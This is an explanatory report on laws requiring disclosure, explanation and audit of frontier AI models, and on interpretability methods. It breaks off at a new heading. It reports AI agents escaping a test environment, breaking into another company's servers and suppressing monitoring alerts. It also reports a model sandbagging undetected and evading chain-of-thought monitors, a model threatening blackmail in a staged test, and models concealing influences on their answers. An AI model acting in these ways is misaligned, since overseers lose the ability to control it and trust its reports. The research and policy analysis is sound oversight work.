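# Mandatory explanation and auditing of advanced AI models before deployment: the arguments for and against

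## Disclosure, explanation and audit: three demands, and what the law already requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, the companies that build these models, choose a design and a large body of data, but they do not write the model line by line like ordinary software. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on the training objective. When a user types a question, the model combines it with the weights in a long chain of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. A developer can copy and inspect every weight and activation, but nobody has written a specification of which ones produce which behaviour.

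Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and outsiders learn it largely from what developers report. One proposed remedy would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model until someone can explain how it works. Another would require independent audits of the model and the company behind it. The main laws in California and New York instead require developers to publish or file statements about their own models and practices.

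Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the checkpoint that a safety team tests may differ from the one that customers eventually use. External deployment, or release, means making a model available to customers or the public. Before release, often for months, the company's own staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that internal deployments face little outside oversight, although developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research. They propose that developers disclose what an internally deployed model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

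### One claim, three demands

Suppose a developer states that its new model "will not help build a biological weapon".

Demanding disclosure means asking the developer to publish specified information or file it with a government office. Here, the developer would disclose the claim, the tests behind it and their results. It might report, for example, that staff biologists asked the model 300 questions about growing and spreading pathogens, and that the model refused to answer 297 of them. The disclosure is false if the developer misstates a result or leaves out a bad one. It can also be accurate but uninformative, if the questions were too easy or if slight rewording would have got the model to answer, and a reader who has only the document cannot tell.

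People who demand an explanation want to know why the model refused. Several causes could have produced the same 297 refusals. Training may have left the relevant knowledge out of the model. The model may have the knowledge but have learned to refuse requests that look dangerous, in which case a disguised request might still succeed. A separate filter may have blocked the answers. Or the model may have detected that the questions were a test, and might behave differently outside one. An explanation is faithful if it names the actual cause. It can be wrong about the model even if it persuades every reader and every published test result is correct. Interpretability researchers try to establish the cause by studying a model's internal computations. The developer, which did not know the cause either, would receive the explanation first, and regulators and auditors could come next.

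An audit requires an auditor who is independent of the developer, works to stated criteria and uses evidence that is not public. She would first have to decide whether "help" means, for example, any accurate answer about pathogens or only help beyond what a trained biologist could find in a library. She would then read the developer's unpublished results, repeat some of the tests with the filters off, and confirm that the checkpoint tested is the one on sale. She would report a conclusion and a degree of confidence in it, known as assurance. Contract or law determines whether the conclusion goes to the company, a regulator or the public. The conclusion can be false because the criteria were lax, the developer withheld evidence, or the auditor wanted the developer's next contract.

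A developer can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It can honestly publish a mistaken belief about its own model, and an auditor can confirm that the 300 questions were fair and the count accurate without learning why the model refused.

### Degrees of compulsion

Any of the demands can carry more or less legal force. At the weakest, the developer may choose whether to publish its biological tests. A law that requires publication usually penalises lies, but it lets the developer sell the model whatever the report contains. A law can also require an outside audit, whose effect depends on the consequences of a bad finding. The strongest form is a release gate, under which the developer may not deploy the model until it has passed a stated check. California and New York require only publication and filing, while Illinois has added independent compliance audits to similar duties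 from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site.

The laws now rely on two documents that developers first produced voluntarily, the safety framework and the system card. In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It defines capability thresholds, promises to test whether a model has crossed one, and commits to some consequence if it has. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks have changed, counts twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a particular model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it usually contains the results of pre-deployment tests and basic details of how the developer trained the model and what its limitations may be.

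In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that the law should require both documents. Under its proposal, the largest developers would publish a framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. Anthropic suggested example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It opposed stricter government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also argued that a company can withdraw voluntary disclosures as its models grow more powerful, and that a statute would prevent this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a light rule that matches what it already does. Its argument about withdrawal holds regardless, but the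 statute would guarantee only that the documents exist, and a company could still rewrite what they promise.

### California: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. The bill that followed, SB 53, was much narrower, and a California State Assembly committee analysis described it as "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53 omits SB 1047's section on third-party audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in the article that audit provisions could return under the next governor.

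SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

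A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capability, measures to reduce the risk, the use of third parties to assess it, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The legislature lets the company decide what to write on each subject. A developer that makes little use of outside assessors could apparently meet the clause on third parties by saying so. The company must review the framework once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification.

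Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, either before or when they deploy it. Frontier developers below the revenue line need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these items counts as the report. Since the report may appear on the day of release, the public has no guaranteed time to study it before the model is released.

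This duty does not cover internal deployment, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law.

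The claim about biological weapons concerns catastrophic risk, the statute's central concept. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere does not count. A large developer that assessed the biological risk would have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. It may cut passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it describes what kind of material it cut and why, and keeps the full version for five years.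 Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer could lawfully publish a false claim that came from a sincere and reasonable misunderstanding of its own model.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the episode met one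 of these last two conditions.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's law closely follows California's SB 53. An amendment replaced New York's definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats SB 53's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Its rules for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly the same, though a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The amended statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states' laws differ mainly in deadlines,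 money and registration.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
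| Maximum civil penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, with renewal at least every two years |

In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses name only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents. The penalties are small compared with large developers' revenue.

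New York has created more institutions to administer and enforce its law. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will administer it, and large developers will fund the office in proportionate shares. The National Law Review explains that developers that fail to register or that file false information face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. The Act's transparency and reporting duties do not require developers to give the centre access to their models.

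### The European Union

European law relies more on giving information to regulators than on publishing it. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for such models. They must also give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", whatever the provider's revenue. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that maximum is far above any penalty in the American statutes.

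A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it must maintain a safety and security framework and give the AI Office each update, as Zhu notes. Charnock and colleagues list the Code with SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the rules that call for private periodic reports. For the biological-weapon claim, a European official may read documentation that the public never sees, while the public in California gets a summary that it can criticise but that few people can check.

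### How well developers disclose

In February 2026, when SB 53 had applied for little more than a month, Wiener thought it too soon to judge the law. The most systematic evidence on disclosure is older than the law and broader in scope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their flagship models, from the sources of training data to the effects after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Exame was still reporting on this third edition in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

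The fall overstates the change in behaviour. The team rewrote many indicators for 2025, as Stanford University (2025) cautioned in its announcement. It also added companies it had never scored before, and had to collect the information itself for six of the 13 companies, whereas all 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted their own reports. Some of the decline is still real. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A low score does not mean that a company broke the law, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to reveal its training data or energy use.

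The findings on testing are more relevant to a safety claim. Companies tended to publish their evaluation results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If the training data had included some of the 300 biological questions, paired with refusals, the model's 297 refusals would be little evidence of how it treats new questions.

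Zhu studied revisions to safety frameworks, which the new laws do regulate. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether the developer's own announcement or changelog disclosed each material change. On a strict standard, which requires the developer to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, 64 per cent of changes were undisclosed. On a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general class of commitment, 30 per cent were. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and on the strict standard developers failed to disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every recent revision of its main framework, while xAI published no account of its four revisions.

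These figures need some caution because Zhu designed the coding scheme himself, a language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and models also ran the reliability checks, so no second person coded the material independently. His legal point does not depend on the exact percentages. California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the developer can do so in general terms without listing the promises it has dropped. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list the changes. A separate review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, and it gave no company more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). SB 53 allows a company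 to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and then follows it.

### Who checks the statements

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The suit relies on public-nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has been open about the incident, in part by publishing technical and independent reports.

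No court has yet tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents in internal use had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report that the company published a month later. OpenAI's disclosures therefore gave the state some of the evidence for its complaint, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

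In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's design as a first step. They say SB 53 relies on companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They think this evidence should then inform better-targeted rules. They argue that much depends on early choices about how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports, and that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

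That design's provisions for trust are much more developed than its provisions for verification. SB 53 requires reports to the Office of Emergency Services, allows the Attorney General to sue, and protects employees who report concerns, but it grants no power to inspect a model or repeat a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Although the paper is an advocacy group's case against extending the law nationwide, the statute's text supports that conclusion. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California recommended further legislation on safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

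Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 "absent" on explanation because the law requires no interpretability work and no examination of a model's written reasoning. A Californian who reads that a new model will not help build a biological weapon can therefore expect the developer's own summary of tests that it chose and judged against its own thresholds. The developer does not have to establish why the model refused to help, and the statute gives nobody outside the company a right to repeat the tests.

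## What it would mean to explain a model

Lawyers, testers and interpretability researchers use the word "explanation" for four different things, and each answers a different question. For the model that refused 297 of 300 questions about pathogens, they might look like this:

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision | Why did this person get this result? | A biologist learns which details in her application led the company to deny her an account |
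| Description of behaviour | What does the model do across many tests? | It refused 297 of 300 questions, and also refused reworded versions |
| Chain of thought | What reasoning did the model write before it answered? | "This could help someone grow a pathogen, so I should decline" |
| Account of internal computation | What inside the model produced the behaviour? | The model has the knowledge, but an internal signal for dangerous requests triggers a refusal |

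An explanation required before release can hardly be a set of reasons for a decision, because the model has not yet affected any customer. It could be a description of behaviour, but developers already publish such descriptions in system cards and similar documents. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows how the two models compared on such tasks, but not what inside them caused the difference. A lawmaker who wants more must be asking for a readable chain of thought or an account of the internal computation.

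### The legal right to an explanation

European law already gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions about themselves. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit too weak. The dispute, under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a company cannot meet this duty simply by handing over its algorithm, because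 that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a similar right against the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank or an employer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank could arguably answer that the system gave her 540 points and that the bank rejects anyone below 600. Neither the bank nor the system's developer would then have to work out how a language model arrived at 540.

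The Court's suggestion about different data is still useful for frontier models. One can test whether something influenced a result by changing it and seeing whether the result changes. Interpretability researchers do the same with a model's activations.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

The computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin both distinguish models that people can understand by design from opaque models that someone explains afterwards. Lenders can use the first kind. A scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment needs no separate explanation. To explain an opaque model, researchers have to fit a simpler account to it. Rudin argues that any such account must be wrong somewhere, since an account that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, and that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models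 instead. Nobody has built a frontier model that works like a scorecard, so people have to explain a frontier model's computation afterwards and check that explanation against the model.

The check covers both faithfulness and completeness, because a faithful explanation can still leave out a cause that mattered. Suppose a separate filter blocked 200 of the 297 answers and the model itself declined the other 97 questions. "The filter blocked them" is then a faithful explanation of 200 refusals but an incomplete explanation of all 297. A researcher tests faithfulness by altering the named cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. She tests completeness by keeping the named causes, removing everything else, and seeing whether the behaviour survives. A full copy of the weights would pass the completeness test, but it would be no easier to understand than the algorithm in the Austrian case.

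### What the chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought is the easiest explanation to obtain, because the model writes it in ordinary language. Unlike an explanation produced afterwards, it can also shape the answer, because the model takes its own reasoning text as input when it continues. But the text may omit other factors that shaped the answer.

Researchers measure the omissions by planting hints. Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a line in which a supposed expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text includes this explanation. Researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Reasoning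 texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these results and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Young put 498 questions to each model, once plainly and once with each kind of hint, making 41,832 runs in all. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. In those runs, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user only 53.9 per cent of the time.

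The exact percentages depend on the scoring method. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count also showed acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suspects that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in the answer. But a keyword can appear in the reasoning without any admission that the hint mattered, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, someone who sees only the answers gets much less information than someone who sees the reasoning.

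*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the models' reasoning text. The models' answers changed accordingly, but the models seldom disclosed the influence. With blatantly misaligned insertions, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and the larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent. A model's later explanation of its answer is therefore weaker evidence of how it reached that answer than the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

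An overseer may not need a full account if the reasoning text reliably reveals misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. Young reviews arguments that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative enough to monitor, as well as findings that seemingly faithful reasoning can omit the factor an overseer needs to see.

OpenAI reports that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial". Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks too. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and stresses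 that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, but it still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The direction of the change is easier to believe than a reassuring claim would be, because OpenAI is reporting an unwelcome result about its own product.

Changes in design could reduce monitorability further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more computation between written words. The safety experts it interviewed did not necessarily believe that the loops had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. A release rule that accepted the chain of thought as the explanation would depend on a property that a developer's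 next model might not have.

### Why single neurons mislead

An account of internal computation has to start from the activations. Studying one neuron, meaning one number among the activations, by seeing which inputs make it large can fail because a network can spread features across several neurons. A feature is some property of the input, such as being about pathogens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes tiny networks trained to store more features than they had neurons. When each feature occurred only rarely, the networks stored the extra ones by giving each a direction across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own, which is called superposition.

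Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, representing each feature as an arrow with one coordinate per neuron. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Let the features be "pathogens", stored as (1, 0); "French", stored as (−0.5, 0.87); and "test", for text that looks like an evaluation, stored as (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adds the two products.

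| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "pathogens" | Reading for "French" | Reading for "test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Test | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Pathogens and French | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only "pathogens" is active, the reading for "French" is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although the text contains no French. The toy networks remove this interference with a function called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The ReLU doesn't correct the readings when two features are active together. In the last row, the readings for "pathogens" and "French" have both dropped to half their proper value, and if all three features were active, both neurons would read zero. The arrangement works only because the features rarely occur together.

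Someone who inspected only neuron 1 would see −0.5 for both a French text and a test, and could not tell them apart. She would have to know the directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks, but they note that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features.

### Probes, autoencoders and circuits

A linear probe looks for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept a researcher has chosen in advance. To detect pathogens, for example, she collects the model's activations on several hundred texts about pathogens and several hundred about other things, and fits the direction that best separates the two groups. She then multiplies the activations for each new text by that direction, and a high score suggests that the model is representing pathogens. Probes are fast and take little compute.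 However, they find only what someone thought to look for, and a high score shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that translates activations into a much longer list of features and back again. It learns the features in training, so the researcher does not need to choose them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. If x is the list of activations, the encoder computes f = σ(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are learned numbers and σ is a function such as the ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero, so the autoencoder must describe each x with a few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature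 is active and give it a name such as "pathogens", though this name is a guess and can be wrong.

Features at one point in a model do not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to fill in the steps. *Circuit Tracing* replaced some of a model's opaque components with more readable ones trained to imitate them. It then traced, for a single prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph. A graph for a pathogen question might run from the words of the question to a "pathogens" feature, then to a "dangerous request" feature, and then to the refusal.

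Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only as far as the two work in the same way. It also covers only one prompt, so explaining 297 refusals could in principle require 297 graphs. In 2025, researchers using the method estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and the cases they published were mostly successes.

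### Interventions

Researchers show that a feature causes a behaviour by intervening on it while the model is running. They can delete the feature from the activations, strengthen it, or swap it for another, then check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The largest recent study of this kind is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), conducted mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final activations at the same and later positions in the text, then averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to remove influences peculiar to one context. With the resulting matrix, an averaged Jacobian, a researcher can translate the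 activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that can be described by a small number of the directions the lens assigns to words.

One of their prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. To test whether this pattern was just a by-product, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the model answered 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes another swap, of "France" for "China". The same edit changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

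Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether any other pattern that encodes the same concept would have worked as well. They split each concept's activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, a measure of its size. They told the model to think of an item in a category and replaced the J-space part of that item's pattern with another item's. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which one theory in neuroscience describes as a small store of information in the brain that many specialised processes can read. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

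An intervention establishes a cause only for the behaviour the researchers tested. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude identified the language of a Spanish passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can therefore hold the same fact in more than one form, and an explanation that is faithful for one task can be false for another.

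To test the claim about biological weapons, the researchers would have to intervene on the refusals themselves. If they suspected that the model had refused because it recognised a test, they could suppress that recognition and ask the 300 questions again. Anthropic suppressed this kind of recognition in Sonnet 4.5 during a staged blackmail scenario. The model had always behaved well in that scenario, but it then threatened blackmail some of the time. Outsiders can repeat such work on open-weight models with the code Anthropic released, but they need Anthropic's permission to do it on Claude.

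### How much of a model these methods cover

Researchers usually grade a sparse autoencoder by variance explained, the share of the variation in a model's activations that it reconstructs. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be badly misleading. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. But about 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction, because of a few enormous activations that often have little to do with the input. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside that direction content, and the autoencoders left 33 per cent of it unexplained. This barely lowered the overall score because content made up only about 0.1 per cent of the total variance. Across the models they tested, 12 to 33 per cent of the content went unexplained.

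The features also varied between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's output had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Two honest laboratories could therefore file quite different lists of the features that matter most in the same model.

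Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards partly remedies this problem. Between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred, but the rate across all features stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, and in models other than Qwen the error on content fell by less than 5 per cent. The largest model in the study has 70 billion weights and dates from 2024, so the results do not directly measure how well autoencoders work on a current frontier model.

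A low share of variance can be misleading too. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations. When Anthropic deleted the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The small part that the lens can read is essential to some of the abilities that worry regulators, while the rest of the model does much that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues add that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

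A law that required developers to explain 90 per cent of a model would mean little unless it specified how to measure that percentage. The autoencoders for Qwen would pass if the measure were total variance, where they score 99.96 per cent, but fail if it were content, where they score 67 per cent. A rule would be easier to test if it named a behaviour, such as refusing to answer questions about pathogens, and required the developer to predict how a stated intervention would change it.

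## Should release wait until a model is understood?

Researchers can sometimes show which pattern inside a model caused a particular answer, as Anthropic did with the spider and the ant. It does not follow that the law should keep a model off the market until someone has done this for the behaviours that matter. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Behavioural tests cannot show how a model will act in situations where nobody has tested it.
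2. Evidence from inside the model can fill that gap.
3. The methods for collecting this evidence are reliable enough, or soon will be.
4. Requiring developers to use them before release would do more good than harm.

The last two premises have to establish more or less depending on what the law would demand. Under a reporting requirement, a developer would state which internal methods it used before release and what they found, even if it had used none. Under a testing requirement, the model would have to pass specified internal tests. For example, it might have to keep refusing the 300 questions about pathogens when its recognition that it was being tested was suppressed. An understanding requirement would forbid release until the developer could explain how the model works.

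A reporting requirement assumes little about how reliable the methods for examining a model are, because a developer can honestly report the results of an unreliable method. A testing requirement assumes that the methods can tell dangerous models from harmless ones on the behaviours it covers. An understanding requirement assumes that the methods can explain the whole model, or enough of it that the rest could not matter.

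*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for looking inside models before release. He wrote that the systems he expected would be so autonomous that it was "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. However, the law he proposed would require companies only to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making interpretability tests compulsory for the time being, because the techniques were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require, though he expected such tests to become a key part of how developers check their most capable models. SB 53 requires less than he proposed, since a developer can comply with it without mentioning interpretability.

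According to Amodei, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet strongly that a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he worried that extremely powerful AI might come first, as soon as 2026 or 2027.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from its main project of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The shift did not require the team to give up the 2027 goal, which was always narrower than full understanding. But Lindsey also writes that methods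 for monitoring activations urgently need improvement and evaluation, which suggests that they do not yet detect most problems reliably.

### Tests that a model can recognise

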